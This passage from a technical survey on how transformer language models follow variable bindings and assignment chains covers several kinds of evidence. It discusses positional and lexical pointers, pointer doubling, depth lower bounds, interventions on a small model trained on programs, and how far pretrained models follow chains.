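| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| No lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Order only, bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Order only, one exact group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

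The researchers emphasise that the full formula scores 0.95 while order alone averages 0.44. This comparison understates how useful order is, because the 0.44 version puts all the probability on one exact group and gets no credit for a near miss. Order with a bell curve averages about 0.76, which is a fairer comparison but still well below the full formula. For Qwen2.5-7B on the same task, the full formula scored 0.92 to 0.94 and order with a bell curve scored 0.78 to 0.86.

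The blur probably starts in the ordering codes. When the team trained probes to identify a group's place from the model's internal states, the probes easily separated the first and last groups, but the middle ones overlapped, and the overlap grew as the list became longer. This fits the continuous direction that Dai and colleagues found, because a longer list would have to fit more places along it. It also fits a result from Feng and Steinhardt, who constructed binding IDs at different distances and found that the model confused pairs whose IDs were too close. The probes alone don't show that overlapping codes cause the errors, but when the lexical or reflexive pointer had no matching item in the original list, the model's answers scattered around the position indicated by the positional pointer.

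A longer list also contains more tokens, so the researchers padded shorter lists to the length of a 20-group list. The results still depended mainly on the number of groups. But with about 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups in the box task, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional signal almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except for the first group. The team suggests this could help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

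In the belief study's two-event stories, every event was either first or last. Ordering IDs work best in those positions, so the results may not hold for a program with many lines.

### Differences between models

A single attention head can use order and name together. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, examined how heads in Llama-3.1-8B match queries with keys in lists of nine objects and boxes. They compared the query-key products for matching and non-matching boxes, and used the difference to find the directions that carry each kind of match. Order usually took up two or three dimensions, and name nine or ten. Exchanging two boxes' order components in the keys moved some of the head's attention from the correct box to the other one. Exchanging the name components also moved some, and exchanging both moved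 most of it. Using random directions instead had a negligible effect. Like the key swaps by Gandikota and colleagues, these exchanges test the query-key match directly.

The balance between order and name varies with the model's design. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, applied the test with conflicting pointers to 22 models, using lists of 20 groups. Rotary position embedding (RoPE) rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on token position. In each of the thirteen models that use RoPE uniformly in all layers, the positional mechanism explained the largest share of answers. The other nine models vary RoPE between layers or omit it from some, and in each of these the lexical or reflexive mechanism explained the largest share. Among answers that one of the three mechanisms explained, the positional share ranged from 65% in Qwen2.5-72B to 22% in the smallest Gemma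 4 model.

The two groups of models also differ in other ways, so the researchers compared small models trained with the same settings. Limiting some layers to nearby tokens did not make the models less positional. Removing RoPE from the remaining layers as well cut the ratio of positional to other answers by about half. But even in the small models with RoPE in every layer, the lexical mechanism was the most common, accounting for 57% to 61% of answers on the box task, so using RoPE throughout a model evidently doesn't guarantee that order will dominate.

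Training data may matter too. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) applied a similar intervention to texts with up to eight objects. It reports that models trained only on text relied mainly on position, while a model also trained on images relied mainly on the content of the question, even when the input was text.

### From a list to a chain

The lists in *Mixing Mechanisms* contain only distinct items, and each retrieved item is the final answer. In the program a = 5, b = a, c = b, the item retrieved for c is b, which the model must then look up. The list experiments do not test such chains, so we can only infer how each kind of pointer would work on them.

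A lexical pointer suits the task because each name it retrieves can serve as the next pointer. The right-hand side of an assignment also comes last in its line, the position where the lexical mechanism was strongest in the lists.

With a pure order code, the question about c gives the pointer "third line", which fetches b. The model then needs the pointer "second line", which it can't get from "third line" alone. It has to convert the name b into the position of the line that defines b. It could do this while reading the program. At the right-hand b in c = b, a head could find the earlier definition of b and store its ordering ID. When asked about c, the model would then go from the third line to the second and then the first without using names again. In a long program, though, a blurred order code could lead to a neighbouring line that belongs to another chain.

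In the tests, the reflexive pointer found "pie" even though "pie" had moved to another group, so it does not depend on a fixed location. A reflexive pointer to b, however, would at first fetch only the name, which the model would still have to look up. It might also match the wrong token, because b appears twice in the program, once where it receives a value and once where c refers to it. A lexical pointer faces a similar ambiguity, because b shares one line with a and another with c. The model would have to tell the left-hand side of an assignment from the right-hand side, which a list of distinct items never requires.

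Feng and Steinhardt's task with an extra step is the closest of these experiments to a chain. For example, the model is told that Elizabeth lives in the capital of France and that the person living in Paris likes tan, then asked which colour Elizabeth likes. LLaMA-65b answered 73% to 79% of these questions correctly. Swapping the binding IDs of only the people or only the countries reduced this to between 24% and 28%, and swapping both restored it to between 71% and 77%. Changing a binding can therefore affect a later inference. But the researchers changed only the binding between person and country, so the result doesn't show what kind of pointer leads from Paris to tan.

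A pair of programs could separate order from name after the first link:

| Line | Original program | Altered program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a = 5 | d = 9 |
| 2 | d = 2 | a = 8 |
| 3 | g = 7 | g = 4 |
| 4 | b = a | e = d |
| 5 | e = d | b = a |
| 6 | f = g | f = g |
| 7 | c = f | c = b |
| Value of c | 7 | 8 |

Suppose the state at the question in the altered program has followed the link from c to b but does not yet contain the number. If the state holds the name b, the model should answer 5 when we insert it into the original program. If it holds only the position "fifth line", the model should answer 2, because the fifth line of the original program is e = d. An answer of 8 would mean that the state already contained the number, and 7 would mean that inserting the state had no effect.

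## How many layers does a chain of a given length need?

Whatever its pointers encode, a model has a fixed number of layers in which to resolve a chain. How far it gets depends on the algorithm. Take a chain of length 8:

```
a = 5
b = a
c = b
d = c
e = d
f = e
g = f
h = g
h?
```

Seven links separate h from a. Each algorithm below first needs one layer of preparation, in which a head copies the left-hand name of every line to the right-hand token. In b = a, for example, the token a then also carries the name b, so later heads can find the line by that name.

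### Three algorithms

*Forward copying* moves the value down the program one line per layer. The line for b gets the 5 in layer 2. A head at the line for c reads from the line for b in the same layer, but the 5 isn't there yet, so the line for c gets it only in layer 3. Moving the 5 to the line for h takes seven layers, and moving it from there to the question takes an eighth.

*Backward following*, also called reference following, resolves the whole chain at the question. In layer 2, an attention head there uses h to fetch g. In layer 3, another head uses g to fetch f, and so on up the chain. Following the seven links takes seven layers, and fetching the constant takes one more.

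*Pointer doubling* is faster because it updates every position at once. If we count the question as one more position at the end of the chain, the line for h is one step up from it and the line for a is eight steps up. In layer 2, each position gets a pointer to the position one step up. In layer 3, a head follows that pointer and copies the pointer stored there, which leads one step further, so every position now has a pointer that spans two steps. Repeating this gives pointers that span four steps in layer 4 and eight in layer 5, so three rounds of doubling are enough to reach the line for a.

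After layer 4, the question holds a pointer to the line for e. The line for e has gone through the same rounds, so it already holds both a pointer to the line for a and a copy of the 5 stored there. In the last round, the question gets the 5 by reading the line for e.

| After layer | Forward copying: lines with a 5 | Backward following: held at the question | Pointer doubling: fetched at the question |
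|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | a and b | g | g, from one step up |
| 3 | a to c | f | f, from two steps up |
| 4 | a to d | e | d, from four steps up |
| 5 | a to e | d | 5, from eight steps up |
| 8 | a to h | a | |
| 9 | a to h, and the question | 5 | |

We can write the doubling compactly with matrices. Let P have a 1 in row i and column j if position j is one step up from position i, and zeros elsewhere. Then P² marks the positions two steps up, and squaring twice more gives P⁸, for eight steps. *Deductive Logic in Language Models* (2025) uses the same comparison for paths in a binary tree.

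Including the preparation, a chain of length n takes n + 1 layers by forward copying or backward following, and log₂ n + 2 layers by pointer doubling if n is a power of two. For a chain of 64 lines, pointer doubling takes 8 layers and the other two methods take 65.

### What theory says about depth

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, proved that a transformer can carry out pointer doubling. Their task is called *k-hop induction heads*. Starting from the last token, one finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the same token, moves to the token after it, and repeats this k times. Without equals signs and line breaks, the program above reads

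a 5 b a c b d c e d f e g f h g h

The final h leads to g, that g leads to f, and so on until the eighth hop reaches 5, so a single chain of length 8 is an 8-hop problem. Chain length does not exactly match the number of hops in every program. If two lines referred to b, the most recent b could be on a right-hand side, and the hop would lead to the wrong token.

The theorem gives a depth of ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2, with one attention head per layer and a width that does not grow with k. The first layer copies each token's predecessor. The second matches names and stores the *position* of the match, and heads in later layers attend directly to stored positions. Eight hops take five layers, as in the table. When k is not a power of two, the logarithm seems to need rounding up instead of down. The formula gives four layers for seven hops, but by then the doubled pointers span only four hops. Depth grows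 with log k under either rounding.

Sanford and colleagues argue that no algorithm could use even fewer layers, but their argument relies on an unproved conjecture about *massively parallel computation*, in which many machines with small memories work on a problem together. In each round, every machine computes on its own data and then exchanges messages with others. The conjecture is that telling one ring of N nodes from two separate rings of N/2 nodes takes a number of rounds that grows at least in proportion to log N. Every node has two neighbours in both cases, so a machine that holds a small part of the graph can't tell which case it is in.

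Sanford and colleagues showed that such machines can simulate each transformer layer in a constant number of rounds. They also turned the ring problem into a k-hop problem. Walking k/2 steps around a ring of k/2 nodes leads back to the start, but on a ring of k nodes it leads to the opposite side. A transformer that resolved k hops in far fewer than log k layers would therefore solve the ring problem faster than the conjecture allows.

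This lower bound applies only if the width times the number of heads is well below k. A wide enough model could gather the whole program in one vector and leave the rest to an MLP, which the theory allows to compute anything. The residual stream of Llama-3-70B-Instruct has 8,192 dimensions, so the bound doesn't really restrict how that model resolves eight lines. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves a limit for a related task without relying on a conjecture, but only for even smaller models. It covers L layers if heads × width × numerical precision is at most n^(2^(−4L)), where n is the input size. With two layers and an n of one million, that maximum is about 1.06, so the result applies to practically no model.

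The advantage of transformers over older architectures is clearer. Sanford and colleagues proved that a recurrent network, which reads its input token by token, needs at least k layers or a width that grows with the input's length. This also holds for newer designs such as Mamba.

### What the trained k-hop models did

Sanford and colleagues also trained small transformers with two to six layers on random sequences of 100 tokens, with up to 16 hops. Four layers were enough for about 4 hops, five for 8 and six for 16. Each added layer roughly doubled the number of hops a model could follow, as the construction predicts.

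The attention patterns in the six-layer model were also close to the construction. A head in the first layer attended to the previous token. Layers 2 to 6 had heads that attended 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 hops back, while exact doubling would need 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8. A four-layer model got 61% of the tokens wrong on 16-hop problems, and none of its heads after the second layer matched any particular number of hops.

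This is good evidence that training can find something like pointer doubling, but the researchers compared attention patterns without intervening on them. Their models' width (128 dimensions) also exceeded the input length, so the lower bound doesn't apply to them. Doubling the width and the number of heads helped about as much as adding a layer.

### Two earlier toy models

An older study, *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO* (Zhang, Backurs and colleagues, 2022), found a slower procedure. It trained BERT and ALBERT, two transformers that read text in both directions, to give the value of every variable in chains of twelve assignments in random order. Each assignment kept or flipped a sign, as in a = +1, b = −a, e = +b.

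Linear probes could read the values roughly in the order of the chain, with variables further from the constant becoming readable in later layers. The relationship between distance and layer was closer to a straight line in ALBERT, which uses the same weights in every layer. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of a loop that resolves one link per pass. When they trained the models on only the first six variables of each chain, ALBERT also solved the next two almost perfectly, while BERT did only somewhat better than chance on the seventh.

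The order in which the values appear fits forward copying but doesn't prove it. If the model followed the references back from every variable in parallel, the values would appear in the same order, because variables further down have more links to follow. The probes can't distinguish these two possibilities.

The sign task also allowed a shortcut. Models trained from scratch learned to find the value of the *last* variable before almost all the others, perhaps by counting the minus signs in the whole text instead of following the chain. An even number gives 1 and an odd number gives −1. The last variable is easy to spot because it occurs only once.

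Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) provide stronger evidence for backward following in *Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*. They trained a six-layer transformer with one head per layer to find paths in trees of 16 nodes. The prompt listed the edges, a goal and the root, and the model had to write the path from the root to the goal. It did so correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. At each fork, it had to determine which branch contained the goal before writing the next node.

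The model solved this by working upward from the goal. Its first layer copied each edge's upper node to the lower node's token, much like the preparation step above, and copied the goal to the end of the prompt. Each later layer then found the edge leading to the current node and fetched that edge's upper node. Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads that do this *deduction heads*. With five layers of these heads, a model can move up five edges.

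To test this, the researchers replaced a head's output on one tree with its output on another. If the head in layer 4 writes only the node three edges above the goal, the swap should not reduce performance as long as both trees have the same node there. For paths of up to five edges, the model kept close to 100% of its performance.

For longer paths, the model also climbed from other nodes in parallel. It stored these partial paths at tokens it no longer needed, such as commas, and joined them at the end of the prompt. Replacing the states at these tokens did not affect predictions on paths of up to four edges, but considerably changed predictions on paths of more than five. Joining partial paths lets the model move several edges at once, which is a step towards pointer doubling. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) proposes a fuller version for models trained on graph search.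 In each layer, attention merges one node's set of reachable nodes with another's, so the sets can double in size.

Brinkmann and colleagues' task was easier than an assignment program in one respect. Each node had one token for when it was the upper end of an edge and a different token for when it was the lower end, so the model never had to determine which end of an edge a node was on. Their detailed analysis covers only edge lists that run from the leaves up to the root.

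### What the theorems leave open

Training may not find suitable weights even when they provably exist. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, studied this problem with a task that alternates k references in the prompt with k fixed rules that the model has to learn. About log k layers are enough to express the solution. But if the training data contain only the full k-step problems, a broad class of learning methods used to model gradient descent needs either data or computing time that grows exponentially with k. This is because a partly correct solution predicts the answer no better than having no solution, so training gets no signal to build on.

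Easier examples remove this obstacle. If the data also include problems with 1, 2, 4 and so on up to k steps, the amount of data needed grows only polynomially. A layer that combines two short jumps gets a useful training signal once the layer before it has learned those jumps. Wang and colleagues found that a standard transformer learned four-step problems from a mixture of one, two and four steps, but not from four-step problems alone. The exponential bound depends on the rules being hidden, so it does not carry over directly to assignment chains, where the prompt contains every link. Sanford and colleagues also gave their models easy examples by training them on a mixture of 0 to 16 hops.

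*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that training finds a two-layer mechanism for a different search task, but the first layer is fixed in advance and the training data is specially designed.

Pretrained models learn from ordinary text and code, where long chains without intermediate values may be rare. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) describes earlier work that found the second half of the layers contributed much less than the first, and found no sign that later layers combined partial results on multi-step questions. That work averaged over all tokens of the answer, which could hide a brief computation at one token. Jin and colleagues tested chains directly and measured a reach of only 1.4 to 3.6 lines in models with 16 to 64 layers. Even at one link per layer, the shallowest model could have reached 15 lines.

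### The trace each algorithm should leave

The 12-layer transformer that Wu and colleagues trained on programs has enough layers for all three algorithms on a chain of eight, so a correct answer would not distinguish between them, but interchange interventions can. As before, value tracing changes 5 to 8, and pointer tracing redirects one reference, here to the matching variable in a second chain of the same length with a different constant.

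| Algorithm | Value tracing | Pointer tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Forward copying | The effect moves down through every line, one per layer, and reaches the question in layer 9. | The effect stays on the redirected line until the number arrives there, then travels with the number. Every pointer affects the question from layer 9. |
| Backward following | The effect stays on the line for a and jumps to the question in layer 9. | Each effect stays on its own line until it reaches the question, starting with h in layer 2 and ending with b in layer 8. |
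| Pointer doubling | The effect jumps from a to b, c, e and the question in layers 2 to 5. | Effects spread to later lines before the number does. They reach the question in groups: h in layer 3, f and g in layer 4, and b to e in layer 5. |

Tracing the value alone might not distinguish forward copying from pointer doubling, since the number moves along program lines in both. Redirecting the reference in f = e helps distinguish them. Under pointer doubling, this changes the state at the line for g in layer 3, two layers before any number arrives there, whereas under forward copying it changes that state only when the number arrives.

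In pointer doubling, every position runs the same steps, so the lines for d, f, g and h also end up with a 5. A probe would find the number there, but an intervention that changed it would not affect the answer to the question about h, which gets its 5 through b, c and e.

A real model may also combine algorithms. Suppose it copies 5 forward as far as the line for d, while at the question it follows the references from h back to d. The value effect would then move down three lines and stay there until layer 6, when it would move to the question. Before that, the pointers on the lines for h, g, f and e would reach the question one at a time. The model would need six layers instead of nine.

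## How does a small transformer trained on assignment programs find the value?

Wu and colleagues trained their transformer only on assignment programs, so it could only have learned to follow chains from those programs. They also tested it at many points during training, which shows how its method changed. They traced in detail how the root value moves through the model, but learned much less about how the model finds the right lines.

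### The programs and the model

Each program has sixteen assignments and a final line that queries a variable, such as `#c:`. The variables are lowercase letters, the constants are the digits 0 to 9, and every character is a separate token. The chain that ends in the queried variable has a length of 1 to 4. The other assignments are distractors, some of which form separate chains while others branch off from the queried one. For example, if the chain is `b = 8`, `q = b`, `z = q` and the queried variable is `z`, the line `r = b` is a branch.

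The generator writes a program line by line. Each line assigns a number with 30% probability and otherwise refers to an earlier variable. The generator chooses which chain to extend by weighting each one by the cube of its length, so it is 27 times as likely to extend a chain of length 3 as one of length 1. It picks the queried variable with the same weights. It then rejects some programs to balance the four lengths in the dataset.

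The researchers chose this procedure because models trained on simpler data had learned shortcuts. For instance, when programs had few long distractor chains, a model could output the root value of the longest chain without following the references. Weighting by the cube produces several long chains in one program, so this shortcut often fails.

The dataset contains 500,000 programs, with 450,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 49,000 for testing. The model resembles GPT-2 and has 37.8 million parameters in 12 layers, each with 8 attention heads. Its residual stream has 512 dimensions, and it uses rotary position embedding. After 15 passes through the training data, or about 105,000 steps, it answered more than 99.9% of the test programs correctly. In another run, the researchers moved 10% of the combinations of variables and numbers from the training data to the test set. Accuracy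 rose in almost the same way, so memorised combinations don't explain the result.

It is unclear whether a program can assign the same variable twice. The paper's grammar would allow a = 1 on one line and a = 7 on a later one, but the printed examples assign each variable only once. If the generator drew the sixteen left-hand letters independently from the 26 available, more than 99% of programs would contain a repeated variable, and the model would also have to choose between old and new assignments. If the generator avoids repeats, the high accuracy shows only that the model can follow references that never change.

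### How accuracy rises during training

Accuracy on the test set rises in two steep steps, with a long plateau between them:

| Training steps | Accuracy | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | about 12% | gives a digit, but not the right one more often than chance |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | about 56% | often gives the number on line 1 or line 2 |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | rises to over 99% | finds the right number wherever it is |

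The step numbers come from the paper's main text, which leaves a gap between 14,000 and 34,000. The figures mark step 14,000 as the start of the second rise.

During the plateau, the model is right in over 90% of programs whose answer is on line 1 and in about 65% of those whose answer is on line 2. This kind of guessing often works because of how the programs are structured. Line 1 always contains a number, because no variable exists yet for it to refer to. A chain that starts there has fifteen more lines in which to grow, compared with four for a chain that starts on line 12, and each extension makes the next one more likely. The root value of a long chain is therefore often on line 1 or, if line 2 also contains a number, on line 2.

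The same rule works poorly for chains of length 1, where the queried variable's own line contains the number and can be anywhere in the program. During the plateau, the model is therefore more accurate on longer chains than on the shortest ones. A researcher who tested only chains of length 4 at this stage could conclude that the model follows references when it is actually guessing based on position.

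Five more training runs with different random seeds went through the same three phases at similar steps. The researchers analysed the internal mechanism only in the original run, so the other models could use different heads or a different route.

### Why the ability appears late

One possible explanation for the plateau comes from Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*. They argue that an attention head can get stuck on tokens that help with easy predictions. Let s_easy be the head's score for such a token and s_ref its score for the token that a reference points to. If the easy token dominates, the share of attention that goes to the other one is roughly

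A_ref ≈ exp(−(s_easy − s_ref))

The training signal that would raise s_ref is proportional to the attention weight A_ref. If the easy token's score is 5 higher than s_ref, A_ref is about 0.7%, and the signal is too weak to change the head's attention much. Once the head attends less to the easy token, A_ref and the signal both grow, and attention can shift abruptly.

Zhao and Du tested this on a small transformer that learned assignments and additions in synthetic code. The model learned to use the variables sooner when they either removed tokens such as = and ; from the code or blocked the training signal from these tokens. Adding noise to the signal from the variable tokens delayed learning.

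Their explanation fits the abrupt rise in accuracy on the assignment programs, but it probably needs some changes. By the time accuracy reaches 56%, the model has probably learned where equals signs and line breaks go, since they are always in the same places. A head that always attends to the number on line 1 is a more likely obstacle at that stage. The equation applies equally well to such a head, but neither study tested this.

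The same theory predicts that a model learns to attend from a variable to its reference before it learns to attend directly to the value. As evidence, Zhao and Du show attention maps from Pythia-1.4B at three points in its training. In English chains, the model attended to the preceding element from early in training. In chains of assignments, a similar pattern appeared later and was weaker. Attention maps don't show whether the model uses what it attends to. They also can't distinguish a head that follows references from one that attends to the previous line in a chain such as `a = 42, b = a`.

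Wu and colleagues didn't test this prediction, because they followed only the number through training. They found that the route for chains of length 1 formed before the route for length 2. The effects on the later lines of longer chains appeared later still and were weaker. This order makes sense if each new link builds on one that already works, as in the easy-to-hard training described earlier.

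### Following one number through the model

One of the example programs in the study contains the chain b = 8, q = b, z = q. With fewer lines and invented distractors, it could look like this:

```
k = 3
m = k
b = 8
q = b
t = m
z = q
#z:
```

The researchers use interchange interventions in which the altered program has a different root value, for example 1 instead of 8. On the program lines, they focus on the right-hand tokens, which in this chain are 8, b and q. In a second experiment, they replace the output of one attention head at one position. For this experiment they use only programs whose answer comes after line 2, so that the early guessing rules can't produce the right answer.

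The results suggest the following route. Head 6.5 means head 5 in layer 6.

| Position | Where the number has its effect | Heads that carry it there |
|---|---|---|
| 8 in b = 8 | input to layer 6 | none needed |
| b in q = b | input to layers 7 and 8 | 6.5 and, to a lesser extent, 7.7 |
| q in z = q | input to layers 8 and 9 | 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4, which also serve the next link in longer chains |
| z in the question | input to layer 10 | none named separately |
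| final colon | output | 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 |

Wu and colleagues call the steps "hops" and don't list the two tokens that each head connects. The table matches heads to links by the layers in which the number appears. It can't show which of the three heads in the third row contributes most in a chain of length 3.

Head 8.3 takes part in both the second and the third link, whereas a separate procedure for each place in a chain would need different heads for each. The researchers conclude that lines at different places in a chain store their information in a similar form, so one head can read several of them.

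The effects on the lines between the 8 and the question are good evidence for forward copying, unlike the single late jump in Qwen3-8B.

The timing is odd for plain forward copying, though. The number could leave its own line in layer 2, after one layer of preparation, but it stays on that line until layer 6. The model may use the layers in between to work out which line refers to which. Changing only the number can't show whether it does, but redirecting a reference could, as in the earlier test for pointer doubling.

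### Separate places for names and numbers

To move the 8 from one line to the next, the model has to find the line by its name and read its number. Wu and colleagues looked for the name and the number in the vector at each line's right-hand token, just before layer 6. They left out programs with the answer on line 1.

The researchers first used principal component analysis to reduce the 512 dimensions to 256. They then trained one linear classifier to predict the number on the right-hand side and another to predict the variable on the left-hand side. A penalty made the classifiers rely on as few components as possible. The number classifier kept 10 components and the variable classifier kept 26, which match the number of digits and the number of letters.

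To check that the model uses this information, the researchers swapped each set of components between an original and an altered program and left the rest of the vector unchanged. The swap had the intended effect in 92.17% of cases for the numbers and 87.08% for the names, so the model uses both sets.

In the lookback account's terms, the name is an address and the number is its payload. For b = 8, the token 8 also holds the name b, which a head must have copied from the start of the line. Another head can then search for b and fetch 8. The pointer is probably the variable's name, since the classifier tested for names and the swap changed them. But the study didn't test cases where name and order conflict, as the experiments with conflicting pointers did, so the model could also use order.

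These swaps are the only experiments in the study that change names inside the model. In a line such as z = q, they change the name being defined, z, but not the reference to q, which the model uses to determine where to go next.

### Why a probe for the whole program failed

The successful swaps may seem to conflict with the failed probe described earlier, which was meant to read the full table of variables and values at each line break. The probe did best at layer 6, where it correctly read about 31% of assigned variables and 9% of whole tables, compared with 21.28% and 7.71% at layer 1.

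The score for whole tables is even weaker than it looks, because the table after line 1 contains only one number. A probe that read this table correctly every time and failed on the other fifteen lines would score 6.25%.

The two results are compatible because they concern different places and different amounts of information. The swaps change one name or one number at the token where the model stores it. The probe tries to read everything assigned so far from a single vector at the end of a line. A model can look up each binding on its own line without collecting them all in one vector. The table also has to include resolved values for variables defined by reference, but by layer 6 the number has not yet moved down the chain.

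The question comes after the program, so the vectors on the program lines are the same whether it asks for z or for t. The model can therefore select the bindings relevant to the question only once it reaches the question. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model tracks only the bindings it needs, but this can't be true of the program lines if they mean the bindings needed for the question.

The probe described earlier, which reads only each line's own value, would test forward copying better. High accuracy on distractor lines would show that the model resolves every chain in advance. Low accuracy would be harder to explain, given how the inserted numbers affect the answer.

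### An early guessing rule survives

If the answer is on line 1, the number mostly takes a different route. In chains of length 2, 3 and 4, it goes directly from line 1 to the final colon in layer 1, before the model could have followed any reference. Chains of length 1 with the answer on line 1 seem to use both routes. The direct route is the guessing rule from the plateau, and it never disappears. Throughout training, replacing the state at the colon before layer 2 changes the answer in over 80% of these programs.

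The rule for line 2, by contrast, affects answers only early in training. Later, the number on line 2 travels along the chain like any other. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model builds its general method on top of its earlier rules instead of replacing them, which challenges a common view of how networks move from shortcuts to general solutions. Their results support this conclusion for the line 1 rule, but the general method did replace the line 2 rule.

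The surviving rule makes the model less accurate on programs of some other lengths. The researchers tested it on programs with 2 to 25 lines. Accuracy stayed high across these lengths when the answer was on line 2 or later. When the answer was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply in programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines.

One possible reason is that the model finds line 1 by its distance from the question. In every training program, the number on line 1 is 64 tokens before the final colon. In a program with ten assignments, it is 40 tokens before. A head that has learned to attend about 64 tokens back would work when a program is a line or two shorter and fail when it is much shorter. The researchers didn't test this, but rotary position embedding gives attention heads information about the distance between tokens.

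The failures also show that the general method doesn't act as a backup for the early rule. If the model followed every chain, and the rule only produced the answer sooner for chains that start on line 1, the model would still get these programs right when the rule failed. Its method for following chains seems to cover only those that start further down, where the rule would have given a wrong answer during training. This gap doesn't show up in training programs because the rule always finds the right line there.

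It is unclear how the model selects between the two routes. The colon may receive the number from line 1 in every program, and something later in the model must then override that number when it is wrong. A simple possibility is that the number from line 1 is a default, and the answer changes only if another number arrives along a chain. The published experiments are consistent with this idea but don't test it.

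### The missing signal in chains of length 4

The route described above is clearest for chains of length 2 and 3. In chains of length 4, the number's effect disappears after the second line in the main analysis. In a separate analysis of the model during training, however, Wu and colleagues describe weak effects on the third and fourth lines that develop late. They attribute the weakness to the difficulty of tracking longer chains.

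Difficulty is not a convincing explanation, because the final model answers programs of all four lengths almost perfectly, so the right number must reach the colon. If the program with b, q and z gets one more assignment, w = z, and the question asks for w instead of z, the vectors on the lines for b, q and z stay exactly the same, because the new line comes after them. If the line for z held an 8 before, it still does. A missing effect on the line for z would mean that the model now gets the number from somewhere else, or that another copy keeps the answer at 8.

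At the question, the model might, for example, follow the references from w to z and from z to q, then read the 8 that has already reached the line for q. The number would move forward one line and the search would go back two, as in the mixed procedure described earlier. Redirecting the reference in z = q could test this, since the change would reach the question before the number does. Replacing the number on several lines at once could test for extra copies.

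The averages also come from different programs. Chains of length 4 start on the first lines more often than short chains do, so the surviving rule for line 1 could explain part of the difference unless the comparison excludes those programs. The analysis during training excluded answers on lines 1 and 2 and still found weaker effects on the later lines.

### Chains of length 13

In training, the model never had to answer a question about a chain longer than 4, but Wu and colleagues tested it on lengths of up to 13. Accuracy stayed high at every length unless the answer was on the first lines. The main text excludes only line 1, while the figure caption says that accuracy also falls with length when the answer is on line 2. The researchers take the high accuracy as evidence of a systematic method that doesn't depend on the lengths in the training data. This would be a remarkable difference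 from the pretrained models tested by Jin and colleagues, which reached fewer than four lines.

The route found by patching can't explain how the model resolves long chains. The number moves through layers 6, 7, 8 and 9. At one step per layer, that gives four steps, which is enough to cross the three links of a chain of length 4 and reach the variable in the question, but a chain of length 13 needs thirteen. Starting in an earlier layer wouldn't be enough either, because copying forward and following the chain backward would each need 14 layers at this length, and the model has 12.

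No experiment shows pointer doubling in this model, and the training questions only involved chains short enough for the slower method. The model could still use pointer doubling, which is faster and would need about six layers, and some of this work could happen in the unexplained layers before the number moves. It could also combine a search back from the question with copying forward from the constant. Training may have encouraged the model to track longer structures, because it learned to predict every token, including which variable comes next on a right-hand side. The generator chose that variable according to chain length, so predicting it well requires some information about how long each chain already is.

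The long programs may also be easier than they look. If they have sixteen assignments, as in training, a chain of length 13 leaves only three lines for distractors. When the root value is on line 3 or later, two of those distractors are lines 1 and 2. The program then contains at most four numbers. One starts a chain of thirteen lines, and the others share at most three lines. A model could pick the right number because so many later lines depend on it, without following the references from the queried variable. This shortcut would almost always work in such a program, although the researchers designed their training data to make it fail.

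A fairer test would put two long chains in the same program. With 26 letters, a program can hold two chains of length 13, with their lines mixed together and a different number at the start of each. The model would have to find the value of the last variable in the chain that starts after line 2, so neither early rule would work. The program would have 26 assignments, only slightly more than the 25-line programs on which the model already did well. Neither position nor chain length would reveal the answer, so high accuracy would be strong evidence that the model can cross more than one link per layer.

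## How far do pretrained language models follow a chain, and what stops them?

The small transformer trained only on assignment programs answered questions about chains of up to 13 lines. Pretrained models are far larger and have seen a great deal of real code, but most become unreliable after two or three lines when they have to answer immediately, without written steps. Jin and colleagues measured this limit and traced what the models compute before they reach it. They then trained a small addition at a single layer, which let one of the models follow chains of about 50 lines.

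### The test

Each program contains two or three chains of equal length. The root values are nouns instead of numbers:

```
K = apple
M = chair
R = M
B = K
D = B
T = R
print(D)
Output:
```

The answer is "apple". This program is in *level order*, with both root lines first, then both second lines, then both third lines. The lines within each level are in random order. In *interleaved order*, the generator merges the chains at random, but still defines every variable before another line refers to it. Because the chains are equally long, a model can't find the answer by picking the root of the longest one.

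The researchers score the answers in two ways. *Choice accuracy* compares only the root values, here "apple" and "chair", so guessing gives 50% with two chains and 33% with three. *Exact accuracy* requires the right noun to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary. If the right answer is "apple", a model that scores "apple" above "chair" but gives its highest score to the letter K is correct only on choice accuracy.

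*Reach* is the longest chain that a model follows with at least 80% accuracy, with interpolation between whole numbers. With three chains, Qwen3-8B has a choice accuracy of 83.5% at three lines and 54% at four, so its reach is

3 + (83.5 − 80) / (83.5 − 54) ≈ 3.1

### Fewer than four lines

Reach was between 1.4 and 3.6 lines in the thirteen base models that Jin and colleagues tested, with a median of 2.2. (A base model has been through pretraining but has had no further training as an assistant.) The table shows choice accuracy with three chains for some of them:

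| Model | Layers | 2 lines | 3 lines | 4 lines | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 50% | 41% | 29% | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 81% | 49% | 32% | 2.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 32 | 95% | 69% | 38% | 2.6 |
| OLMo-3-32B | 64 | 99% | 68% | 43% | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 98% | 83.5% | 54% | 3.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 62 | 100% | 96% | 69% | 3.6 |

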